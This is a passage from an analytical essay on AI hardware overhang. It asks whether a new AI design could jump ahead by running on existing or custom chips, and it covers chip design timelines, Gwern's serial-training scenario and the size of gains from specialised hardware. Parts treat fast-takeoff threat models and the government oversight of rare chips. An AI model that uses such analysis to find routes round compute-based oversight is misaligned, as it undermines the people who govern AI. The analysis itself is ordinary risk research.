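The time they would need depends on how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The older figure for image recognition, a halving of the necessary computation every 16 months, equals only 1.7 times a year. At the sixfold rate, researchers would close a gap of 1,000 in a little under four years, well over the two years that Byrnes allows.

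The same rate can be used to estimate how long a mismatch penalty might delay a new design. A design that improved sixfold each year would make up for a penalty of 10 in about 15 months, a penalty of 100 in about two and a half years, and a penalty of 300 in a little over three years. These are the times needed to reach a fixed level of performance on unsuitable chips. Overtaking the transformer would take longer, because the transformer improves too. If both improved sixfold a year, a design that started behind would stay behind, so it has to improve faster than the transformer as well as start from a better idea.

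Recent experience shows that better software can achieve a great deal without a matching increase in hardware. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than five times as many as GPT-4 took in 2022, and some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

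These gains came as a fast trend rather than a single jump. Developers are already finding better uses for the chips every few months, which weakens the assumption that a powerful new use has to arrive all at once. The gains also make an overhang larger in one respect. If the hardware triples each year while the algorithms improve sixfold, the number of copies of a system with fixed abilities grows eighteenfold.

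Byrnes doesn't think this record applies to his scenario. In a note added in July 2026, he wrote that the usual story of many small improvements to language models is somewhat misleading. To the extent it is true, he attributes it to features of language models that a brain-like design wouldn't share, especially their reliance on large amounts of data and compute. He also expects that as soon as researchers understand the brain's method in outline, about 100,000 neuroscience papers will become useful and let them fill in the missing details quickly. Nobody can check either claim until such a design exists.

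### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs often produced sudden progress, the history of technology should contain some examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. He was looking for a steady trend that paused because of an outside cause, followed by rapid growth back to the old trend as people used inputs that had improved during the pause.

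The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years. The record still didn't quite reach its earlier trend, and another pause followed. Heninger adds that few people put much money into the record. In a more important field, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

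His main concern was a government ban on AI progress, and several of his explanations apply only to bans. For example, governments rarely lift restrictions completely, and investors and talented people leave a restricted field. He also argues that a ban would slow the progress of AI chips by removing many of their buyers. That wouldn't happen while researchers look for a new design, because companies that use transformers would keep buying better chips.

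Heninger treats new designs as a separate question, but two of his cases are relevant. Particle accelerators progressed slowly as each design reached its limits and quickly when a new one replaced it. Optical cables went through several generations, most of which needed one important change. The fourth generation needed three changes at once, so it came later than the trend suggested, but faster growth then caught up with the trend. An AI design that needed a new learning method, new software and a new way to use the chips might follow the same pattern. The rapid growth in accelerators and cables took years, though.

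Readers of Heninger's post suggested other examples, including the limits on warships that the great powers agreed in 1922. After the limits ended, the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly, and the aircraft they carried had improved throughout the pause. Heninger checked the tonnage of the great powers' navies and found signs of an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the others. But the data were very unreliable, and navies grow mostly because of wars.

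A second reader argued that deep learning already provides examples, since researchers have often beaten records soon after better hardware let them try more demanding algorithms. AlexNet is one such case, and its success on ordinary GPUs in 2012 is the best precedent for a new design that suddenly makes good use of existing chips. But it greatly improved performance on only one kind of task, and years of further work followed. According to another reply, on AI Impacts's own site, other technologies may be poor guides because progress in most of them depends mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper.

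### How often new designs arrive

An overhang is larger if the field goes a long time without a new design while the stock of chips grows. Scott Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten suggests that such gaps are not very long. He lists neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. The rule of thumb he applies to the transformer also gives a one-in-four chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years.

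Byrnes expects his new design between 2030 and 2050. The rule gives roughly a 40% chance that the next advance as large as the transformer comes in that period, and about the same chance that it comes sooner. But these calculations are based only on an advance's importance, and most important advances wouldn't produce a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

Alexander thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. A new design that shares that much with the transformer would probably still spend most of its time multiplying matrices, so its mismatch penalty on GPUs and TPUs could be small. The last two advances on Alexander's list used transformers and needed no new chips.

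When the transformer stops improving, he expects laboratories to have several unused ideas and to need only a few months to find out which works. The successful design would therefore get frontier levels of compute within months of its first success. He expects progress to then continue at the old rate, but that depends on how much better the new design is, and his argument assumes it is no better than it needs to be to sustain that rate.

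### Using up the chips early

In 2023, Sam Altman defended the proposal to build advanced AI early. The proposal assumes that the best systems would then always need a large share of the world's computing power, so no single breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them, and society would encounter each level of capability while it was still expensive and rare.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject it on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence has thresholds. Humans evolved gradually from apes but then changed the world much faster than other animals could adapt. Similarly, an AI system that took much of the world's computing power to run might be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster and smarter systems could soon follow. Yudkowsky and Soares see a lot of room for such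 improvements, because a large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a gradual approach would achieve its purpose. Developers don't know how to make AI systems care about what people want, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to learn how from an early series of ever smarter systems.

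Another, simpler problem with the proposal is that chips running transformers can be switched to another kind of model, so chips already in use still count towards an overhang. The best systems would stay expensive only if the transformer remained the most efficient use of the chips, and a breakthrough would end that. The race has also encouraged companies to build more hardware. The world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and the five leading developers still used less than half of it.

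If the race led companies to buy large numbers of chips that run only transformers, or only one model, a different design could not use those chips. Hardly any of the chips installed today are that specialised.

### Byrnes's premise in late 2026

Byrnes's scenario depends on his belief that language models will never become superintelligent. He didn't argue for this in *Foom & Doom 1*, and he expected it to become clear quite soon whether he was right. He thought language models would never, for example, start a company without human help and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue. He expected them to remain research tools, like a code editor or a search engine.

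He also had to explain why nobody had already found the better design. He compared it with the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had solved it even though it had carried a million-dollar prize for decades, but he thought it might still have a short and elegant proof. Mathematicians proved it in November 2026 with the help of AI.

His original point still holds, since valuable ideas can stay hidden for a long time. But his claim that language models would remain ordinary tools now looks much weaker. AI systems that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may also be able to find a better learning algorithm, if one exists. METR's finding that AI-assisted research accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is also evidence against his claim. Neither result shows that language models will become superintelligent in every field.

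It matters for the hardware whether language models discover the new design themselves, though Byrnes wasn't sure that it mattered, because he was concerned with what would happen afterwards. AI agents that discovered a design could start on its software the same day, so translation would be less likely to take years. But the chips would already be running very capable AI researchers, and the laboratory would take chips away from them only if the new system achieved more on those chips than they did. The new system would therefore have to compete with the language models that discovered its design, rather than with those of 2025, which Byrnes used for comparison.

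## If a new design needs new chips

A new design may run so badly on existing chips that its discoverers can do little with it until someone builds better ones. The retooling time, which is usually long, runs from when engineers know what chip the design needs to when enough of those chips are working to matter. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, observe that AI changes over months and hardware over years, so chip designers have to guess what models will need before the models exist.

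### From an idea to a working chip

Engineers first choose the chip's architecture, including the operations it will perform and how its memory will supply the data. They then describe the circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which sets out how data moves through the chip at each tick of its clock. Software turns this code into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them. The engineers also have to verify that the circuits work as intended, that signals arrive on time and that a factory can make the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, each stage takes several rounds because engineers have to balance speed, power use and area.

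At tape-out, the design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon, and a packaging plant joins the processor to its stacks of memory. When the first chips come back, engineers test them and write software for them. If they find a serious error, the corrected design has to go through the foundry again, which can take months. Volume production and installation begin only after testing and any corrections.

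OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best-documented recent example, although accounts of its speed start the clock at different points. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), those nine months began with the first RTL code, and the project took just under 20 months from its first architecture to its first chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, start with the hiring of the team in the middle of 2024, about 16 months before tape-out. Together, these accounts give roughly this timetable:

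| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the team and choose an architecture | Mid-2024 to early 2025 | 7 |
| Write, lay out and verify the circuits | Early 2025 to November 2025 | 9 |
| Make and package the first chips | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 |
| Test the chips, write software and prepare for production | May 2026 to the end of 2026 | 7 |
| Make and install chips in volume | 2027, mostly towards the end | 12 |

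The whole process takes about three and a half years, and the nine months that OpenAI advertises are just over a fifth of that. The step in the last row of the table is planned but has not happened yet.

Established chipmakers also need most of a year after tape-out. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia finished designing Rubin in October 2025 and was just starting to ship systems to customers in August 2026.

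Jalapeño's matrix circuits resemble those of Google's TPUs, but anyone who discovered a truly new AI design would have to decide which operations to build into a chip while they were still changing the design. They could lose time by waiting for the design to settle, or start sooner and risk building the wrong chip.

### Where AI saves time

AI has so far saved the most time before tape-out. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave an example in a talk that PC Gamer reported. Nvidia builds its chips from a library of 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits, which it has to adapt to each new manufacturing process. This used to take eight people about ten months, but an AI program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU. A new GPU doesn't arrive ten months sooner, because other teams work on the rest of the chip at the same time. Dally also said that AI was still "a long way" from designing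 chips without human input, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is more optimistic. He expects AI to cut the full design cycle from about 18 months to a few weeks. The speedup for Jalapeño was much smaller, but *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time.

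AI helped OpenAI's engineers most with the parts of chip design that resemble programming, and Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* quotes OpenAI's Chris Leary as saying that AI was much better at such work. The engineers used XLS, an open-source tool that lets them describe circuits in something close to ordinary code and translates it into Verilog, a standard language for circuits. AI helped far less with the physical layout, which still depended largely on Broadcom and human engineers.

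Some of the speed may also be due to Broadcom. Tom's Hardware reports that designing an ASIC from scratch usually takes 18 months to two years, and that Broadcom saves time by reusing circuits across customers' chips. Nobody has published an estimate of how long Jalapeño would have taken without AI.

The models improved a lot during the project. The engineers started with models such as o3, a 2025 reasoning model, and ended with early versions of GPT-6 Astra that could work directly in Verilog and almost operate some of the design tools unaided. In November 2026 OpenAI described using its models to design a small processor core from a written specification and to improve AMD's hardware. OpenAI and Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, are also developing a model that will run Synopsys's tools itself. The physical layout may therefore not stay slow for long.

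AI also shortens the work after the first chips arrive. In one test, OpenAI's models improved the software for running attention on Jalapeño, raising the chip's speed almost 300-fold in about 40 hours, from 0.31% of its theoretical limit to 88.94%. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5%, so programmers could do much of their work for a new design while the factory was still making the chips.

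### What still depends on factories

Even if Dean is right and design time shrinks to almost nothing, a project like Jalapeño would still take about two years from tape-out to large numbers of installed chips. The first chips would be in use after about 13 months. AI might shorten testing by a few months, but it can't do much to reduce the time a wafer spends in the factory.

Tom Davidson made a similar assumption in his model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He allowed an average of one year between a better chip design and the sale of the first chips, whether or not the design needed a new factory. He expected it to take months or years more to make enough of the new chips for them to form a large share of the world's computing power. He agreed that the delay could be much longer if suppliers also had to build factories for the machines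 that go into chip factories. He thought longer delays would make software relatively more important to the speed of takeoff.

Whether a new AI design needs new factories depends on how much its chip differs from existing ones. A foundry can print a different arrangement of ordinary circuits with the machines it already has. A chip that calculates with light, or that needs a new kind of memory, might require a new manufacturing process. Even Cerebras, which uses ordinary circuits, needed a custom process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to connect the parts of its wafer-sized chip. Taalas can turn a new model into hardware in two months only because it leaves most of its chip unchanged.

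So a chip can be highly specialised even though the factory that made it is not. This weakens the protection that a mismatch gives, because AI companies' spending on transformer chips also pays for factories that could later make something else. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps tripling each year, as it did in 2025, a year's production is twice the stock at the start of the year. If a new design had a mismatch penalty of 16 on all the old chips, and a tenth of the year's production went to suitable chips, those chips would do about three times as much work for the new design as all the old chips combined, and even eleven days' total production would match the old stock if it all went to suitable chips.

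The discoverers would have to get that production from someone else, though. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all design their chips with partners such as Broadcom and Marvell, and have them made by foundries such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Packaging plants have also been a persistent bottleneck. A company with a new chip would need the same few suppliers to displace orders from some of the world's richest companies, and probably its own GPU orders too.

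Installing the chips adds another delay. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, but installation of the first gigawatt was due to begin only in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom that month was for ten gigawatts, and Tom's Hardware reported that the target for installing all of it was the end of 2029. Shan and colleagues say that electricity limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does, and that connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it. Some companies install their own gas turbines to avoid the wait.

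Whoever discovers a new design could avoid much of this by replacing the chips in data centres that already have power. They would have to give up the income from the old chips, and the new ones would have to work with the existing cooling. But if the new chips did 16 times as much useful work with the same electricity, most owners would soon replace the old ones.

### How steep the gain would be

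The length of the roll-out matters as well as the delay before it. If a new design has an efficiency gain of 16 and a mismatch penalty of 16, it only matches the transformer on existing chips. New chips that remove the penalty would each do 16 times as much for the new design as an old chip did.

If that gain arrived evenly over three years, it would be about 2.5-fold a year, less than the roughly sixfold annual improvement in algorithms, and would make algorithmic progress about one and a half times as fast. If it arrived over six months, laboratories would get two years' worth of algorithmic progress in half a year. That would be a jump, but a much smaller one than Steven Byrnes expects.

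The gain probably wouldn't arrive evenly. While a laboratory is replacing its chips, the work it can do with the new design, compared with the start, is

work = (1 − *f*) + 16*f*

where *f* is the share of chips it has replaced. The old chips contribute the first term and the new chips the second. If the laboratory replaces them at a steady rate, the gain comes early:

| Share of chips replaced | Work compared with the start | If full replacement takes three years | If it takes six months |
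|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times | 7 months | 5 weeks |
| 47% | 8 times | 17 months | 12 weeks |
| 100% | 16 times | 36 months | 26 weeks |

The first fifth of the new chips quadruples the laboratory's capacity, and the other four-fifths only quadruple it again. Even a three-year replacement would therefore bring a fourfold gain in its first seven months, a period in which algorithms would normally improve about threefold. Factories usually start slowly, so the fourfold gain would probably take longer than that. Most of Jalapeño's output in 2027, for example, should come near the end of the year.

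Faster chip design weakens the protection in two ways. It shortens the wait for the first suitable chip, and it can also make the gain steeper, because the first chip for an unfamiliar design is unlikely to be the best one and its successors would arrive sooner. If each generation of chips halved the penalty, reducing it from 16 to 1 would take four generations. At 18 months per generation, the gain would take six years, or about 1.6-fold a year. At six months per generation, it would take two years, or fourfold a year. Factories could not at present keep up with the faster schedule, as they would need to.

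Faster, cheaper chip design might also prevent some jumps over a decade or so, because an unusual AI design could get its own chip before it had many users. If AI cut the design cost in Thompson and Spanuth's example to a tenth, the specialised chip with only 15,000 buyers would cost $250 instead of $2,050. Researchers could then test unusual designs on suitable hardware while the designs' advantage was still modest, so fewer improvements would build up unused. For a design discovered next year, though, faster chip design would mostly just shorten the wait.

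### Gwern's serial training scenario

In the 16-fold illustration, everyone can eventually buy the new chips. Gwern Branwen's 2024 essay *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* considers a case in which one company already has them.

Gwern imagines a company that has spent more than $50 billion on about a million GPUs and as much again on the data centre around them. He asks what change in training could make this a bad investment. Models might start to learn mainly by searching through many attempts at a problem. That would do the company little harm, because separate GPUs can make separate attempts, though it might have paid 20% more than necessary by putting them all in one place.

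The company would be far worse off if training became highly serial. Researchers might find a way of adjusting the weights that needs much less data but can't easily be divided among machines. They might return to recurrent networks that have no parallel training method, or find that a model learns best from billions of tiny updates made one after another. Or they might learn to create the most useful example for the model to study next, so that large batches of ordinary examples would add little.

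In any of these cases, the main training run might occupy a few dozen GPUs, or perhaps a hundred. The rest of the data centre could run older models. Adding its GPUs to the training run would only slow the run down, because the GPUs would have to wait for data from each other.

The best hardware would then be a single chip that completes each training step as quickly as possible. Suppose it takes one millisecond per step, while an Nvidia B200 takes 50. A run of about 16 billion steps would take half a year on the fast chip and 25 years on the B200. Gwern put the probability of a serial shift below 25%, but he thought a company spending $100 billion should spend at least $100 million on insurance against it, and suggested buying options on future Cerebras chips.

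The 25-year figure depends on rivals keeping their slow chips, which they wouldn't do. A rival that got the fast chips a year after the leader would finish its own run about a year after the leader. So the lead would last roughly as long as it took rivals to learn of the method and get the chips. If they had to develop a chip from scratch at Jalapeño's pace, they would have their first usable ones after about two and a half years. A lead of that length could still be decisive in AI.

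A factor of 50 may also be too high. Gwern cites a Cerebras test in which each step of a scientific calculation took 28 microseconds, compared with about 2,000 on a cluster of CPUs. He calls this more than 200 times as fast, but those figures give a ratio of about 71, and the comparison isn't with GPUs. A later Cerebras figure for running a 70-billion-weight Llama model is 20 times the speed of H100s. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the shortest time per token on recent Nvidia systems was 2.7 to 4.1 times as long as Jalapeño's.

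These last two comparisons involve inference rather than training, but they suggest a range. If the leader's chip were 20 times as fast as a GPU, a rival with GPUs would need ten years to match the leader's half-year run. If it were four times as fast, the rival would need two years and might well start at once.

Rivals are also more likely to have fast chips than they were in 2024. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was already running one of its models on Cerebras hardware. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, named Cerebras as a supplier alongside Nvidia and AMD. StorageReview reports that Nvidia has added Groq's chips to its Vera Rubin systems, which will put very fast hardware in many more data centres.

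However, most of this hardware is for inference. Groq's chips can't train a model, and OpenAI didn't design Jalapeño for training either. Of the fast chips that Gwern considered, only those from Cerebras would clearly work. But serial training needs few chips, so a laboratory with a modest number of Cerebras machines might follow the leader quite quickly. A laboratory without any would have to buy some, if they were still for sale. Gwern suggests that a company that discovered a serial method should buy up the supply, or Cerebras itself.

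Rivals might instead find a way to make the method parallel, as ParaRNN did for some recurrent networks. They can now use AI systems that do mathematics to help with the search. But if the method needs its serial steps to work well, the search would fail.

Slow training would restrain the leader too. A serious mistake could force it to repeat a half-year run, and spending more money wouldn't make the second run faster. But the finished model might run well on ordinary GPUs. Gwern expects this, since he advises a company that falls behind to train a serial model on whatever fast chips it can get and then deploy it in its GPU data centre. The leader could therefore still run many copies as soon as training ended.

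### Who could run the system

If the finished system needs unusual hardware, few organisations will be able to run it, and how few depends on the mismatch penalty. Suppose each copy needs 100 suitable chips, and an organisation with none of them obtains 100,000 ordinary GPUs. With a penalty of 16, it could run 62 copies. With a penalty of 1,000 it could run one, and with a penalty of 10,000 it could run none at a useful speed. A moderate penalty therefore makes the system more expensive for outsiders to run but doesn't prevent them from running it.

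In an online discussion, one participant was willing to bet that custom hardware would make the first transformative AI less than ten times as fast as it would be on the chips of other large AI companies. A speed-up that small would make control through hardware almost useless. Another participant thought a hundredfold speed-up from a custom chip was more plausible, because a brain does far more in parallel than a GPU. But he expected an ordinary custom chip to hold others back for only a year or two. Stranger technology might hold them back somewhat longer, until someone reinvented, stole or reverse-engineered it.

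During those years, a government could oversee the system more easily than systems that run on GPUs, which are spread among thousands of owners. It could require the few foundries able to make the chips to report who ordered them. Someone who stole the complete chip design would still need one of those foundries. New chips are also hard to develop in secret. The Decoder notes that rumours of OpenAI's chip plans had circulated since 2023, three years before the company announced Jalapeño. But outsiders who hear about a new chip may not learn what kind of model it is for.

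The same scarcity would give the chips' owners a great deal of power. Nvidia sells GPUs to almost anyone who can pay, whereas a laboratory that designs its own chip can keep all of them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already design chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into doing so. A laboratory that discovered a new AI design could have its own team develop the chip without telling competitors what the chip needed to do.

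Its competitors might struggle to catch up even after they found out. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI with less success, so money alone doesn't produce a good chip quickly. AI design tools may help competitors catch up. OpenAI and Synopsys plan to sell their chip-design model to other companies, and Synopsys is preparing its own agents for release in late 2026. As these tools improve, a second company could make the chip sooner, which would shorten both the leader's advantage and the period when a government could easily track every owner.

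In Gwern's scenario, a government could use a register of rare chips to see who could train such a model, but not who could run it, because anyone who stole the weights could use ordinary GPUs.

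## Whether specialised chips could cause a jump in current designs

Specialised chips could also cause a sudden jump without any new AI design, by making transformers much faster or cheaper to run. How large that jump could be depends on how far today's chips are from the best possible chip for transformers.

### The dispute over what is left to gain

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) presented a program that arranges the parts of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. The paper prompted a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *ML is now automating parts of chip R&D*, about how much better AI chips could become. One participant expected custom chips to run new kinds of AI 10 to 1,000 times as fast and existing kinds 2 to 50 times as fast. Another replied that GPUs and TPUs had already achieved most of this gain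 by devoting a larger share of their transistors to useful arithmetic than CPUs do. That share can't exceed 100%, and the second participant thought less than a tenfold gain remained.

The first participant largely agreed, saying that TPUs were probably within a factor of four of the practical optimum for the work they do and that the factor of 1,000 was a comparison with CPUs. Even as a comparison with CPUs, 1,000 may be too high. It was based partly on estimates that GPUs are 5 to 10 times as fast as CPUs for deep learning and that TPUs are another 15 to 30 times as fast as the hardware Google used before. Multiplying the two estimates probably counts some of the gain twice, since the first TPU had 29 times the throughput of a CPU and 80 times its energy efficiency, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*.

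In a separate online exchange, a cryptography researcher proposed a factor of 100,000, based on what bitcoin miners gained by moving from GPUs to ASICs. But bitcoin mining repeats one small fixed calculation and needs hardly any memory, while a language model must fetch billions of weights from memory. If specialised chips really were 10,000 times as fast as GPUs, an hour on one would equal more than a year on a GPU, and nobody would train models on GPUs.

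### Speed for one user

The critic's ceiling applies to the total arithmetic a chip can do. It has little bearing on how soon one user gets an answer, which depends mainly on how quickly the chip can fetch the model's weights.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its best model, could run at up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras (2026) says that the weights and numerical precision are the same as in the standard service, which would mean that the speed doesn't come from shrinking the model. Some of the difference may still come from how OpenAI runs its standard service, because a GPU answers each user faster if it serves fewer of them at once. Edwards's *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (2026) notes that Anthropic sold a premium mode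 for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran at about 2.5 times the normal speed.

Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3SR, provides a smaller speedup over a better baseline. It keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory and only generates text, while ordinary Trainium3 chips process the prompt. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, the combination runs Amazon's Ergo model at up to 2,200 tokens per second, about five times the speed of Trainium3 alone, which reaches just over 400.

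Taalas's HC1 runs a small Llama model at about nine times Cerebras's speed. The forum's larger predictions about speed per user therefore look reasonable, at least for small models.

### Total output

The critic was closer to the truth about total output. *Defying Moore* splits AI chips' gains into those from smaller transistors and those from specialisation. Chipmakers label each generation of transistors in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations.

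To estimate the gain from transistors, the study divides a model's running time into work limited by arithmetic, work limited by memory bandwidth, and work limited by other delays. It then asks how much faster each part would run if a chipmaker moved the same chip from 12 nm to 3 nm. Arithmetic would run 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits would fit and each could run 2.2 times as fast. Memory bandwidth would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the processor's transistors. For a workload resembling a language model, with 64% of the time in arithmetic, 26% in memory and 10% in other delays, the total is

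speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Three generations of transistors are usually expected to bring an eightfold improvement. Most of the shortfall from that figure comes from the quarter of the work that is limited by memory.

To estimate the gain from specialisation, the study simulates Galileo, a chip that nobody has built. Galileo uses old 12 nm transistors but omits circuits that neural networks don't need and moves data more efficiently. The study compares two versions of it with Nvidia GPUs on a standard set of tasks, including image recognition, recommendation and language:

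| GPU | Galileo's speed, inference | Galileo's speed, training | Work per unit of energy, inference | Work per unit of energy, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (7 nm) | 2.5 times | 2.2 times | 7 times | 6 times |
| H100 (5 nm) | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 3.8 times | 3.0 times |

Galileo achieves this with older transistors. In the study's model, the A100's newer transistors account for a factor of 1.6 on a typical mix of tasks, and the H100's for 2.0. If Galileo gained as much from newer transistors, its lead in inference would be a factor of about 4 over the A100 and 2.8 over the H100. These figures fit the forum estimate of a factor of four. The lead is smaller over the newer GPU, as expected if Nvidia's chips are becoming more specialised.

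A real Galileo might not do so well. It has less than half the memory of the GPUs it competes with, which would be a serious handicap with today's large models. It was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the one transformer among the tasks, because the H100 can switch to 8-bit numbers. The comparison also assumes good software, which new chips often lack.

### Energy and cost

Many AI companies now have less electricity than they want, so work per unit of energy may matter more to them than speed. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), Trainium3 produces over five times as many tokens per megawatt as Trainium2 at a similar speed per user. Both are AI chips, so this is the gain from one generation to the next, and newer transistors, faster memory and further specialisation all contributed to it.

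The next generation may gain less. Hardwareluxx reports that Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, should have ten times Trainium3's speed at 4-bit arithmetic but only five times its memory bandwidth and twice its energy efficiency. A data centre with a fixed power supply would therefore get about twice as much arithmetic from the new chips, rather than the tenfold increase implied by rated operations per chip.

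Costs are the hardest to compare. OpenAI gave no price for Ultrafast. In December 2026 Nvidia and Cerebras announced systems that use Nvidia's GPUs to process the prompt and Cerebras wafers to generate the answer. Cerebras describes these systems as serving the premium end of the market, which suggests that very fast tokens still cost more than ordinary ones. So a company could offer answers 14 times as fast without being able to afford many more of them.

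### Why specialisation pays only once

If a GPU uses a quarter of its capacity for useful work, a perfect chip of the same size could do four times as much. That chip would have no waste left to remove, so further progress would have to come from better transistors, memory and algorithms, which would also improve GPUs.

Chipmakers can still find several gains of this sort, and a series of them can look like a steady trend. For example, they have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and 4 bits, and each halving allowed more arithmetic on the same chip. Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1.

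The person who started the LessWrong discussion expected better chip layouts to add perhaps 10% to performance per dollar in the first year, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third. If the gains kept halving, they would never total more than about 21%. The layout program mainly saved time. In one test, its chip used 4% less power than the engineers' version and took up almost exactly the same area.

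AI could help engineers find the remaining gains sooner. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) reports that AI agents at Amazon helped produce a circuit that was nearly 30% more energy efficient. Amazon wants such agents to work for a week at a time with little human help. Compressing ten years of these improvements into one would make that year's gain unusually large, but it wouldn't increase the total gain possible.

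A one-off gain looks smaller the faster everything else is improving. If recent trends continue, chips and algorithms together will multiply usable computing power by about 18 each year. At that rate, a fourfold gain from specialisation equals about six months of ordinary progress, and a tenfold gain equals less than ten months.

A tenfold gain that reached every chip within a month would still be a sudden jump. The same gain spread over three years would speed up the trend by only about a quarter. Even that estimate counts some progress twice, because better chips already account for part of the trend.

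### Reaching many chips at once

Companies seldom replace all their chips quickly. OpenAI offered Ultrafast to a small group of customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew. Amazon plans to add Trainium3SR capacity over several months. If a company replaced 5% of its chips with ones that each did ten times as much work, its total output would rise by only 45%.

Software improvements can spread much faster than new chips. OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in a day, a fivefold change that no chipmaker could have delivered to every customer so quickly. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to efficiency gains in OpenAI's models, inference methods, and other software and hardware, though competition may also have influenced the price.

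More software gains of this kind may be possible. If better software raised the average utilisation on Nvidia's own clusters from 20% to 50%, the same chips would do 2.5 times as much training within days.

A specialised chip could produce a sudden gain if many copies were already installed when programmers learned to run a much better model on them. Something like this has happened on a small scale. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that OpenAI used Cerebras's third-generation wafers for a reduced coding model in February 2026. Six months later, wafers of the same generation were running GPT-5.6 Sol at full size.

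### Models that reason for longer

Many current models do better when they write out more reasoning before they answer. In ten minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol can write roughly 32,000 tokens at its standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, or 450,000 at 750 tokens per second. If each doubling of the reasoning raised its score by the same amount, a user who waits ten minutes would get nearly four such increases at once.

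But someone willing to wait two hours and twenty minutes could get the same answer from the slower chips. Faster chips therefore make a model's best work available sooner, which matters a lot in an emergency or a conversation, but they don't improve it. The longer answer also costs 14 times as much unless the price per token falls. A chip that made tokens cheaper but no faster might do more for capability, because a laboratory could then afford long reasoning on every problem.

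### A day of agent work

Faster answers could matter most if they speed up AI research. An agent repeatedly reasons, calls a tool such as a program or a web search, and waits for the result. A faster chip shortens the time spent reasoning but not the wait, so Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup here too.

Cerebras tested this on whole tasks. Ultrafast finished a sample of professional assignments 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, 6.9 times as fast. If the model ran 14 times as fast throughout, generating text must have taken about 88% of the standard service's time on the assignments and 92% on the exam questions.

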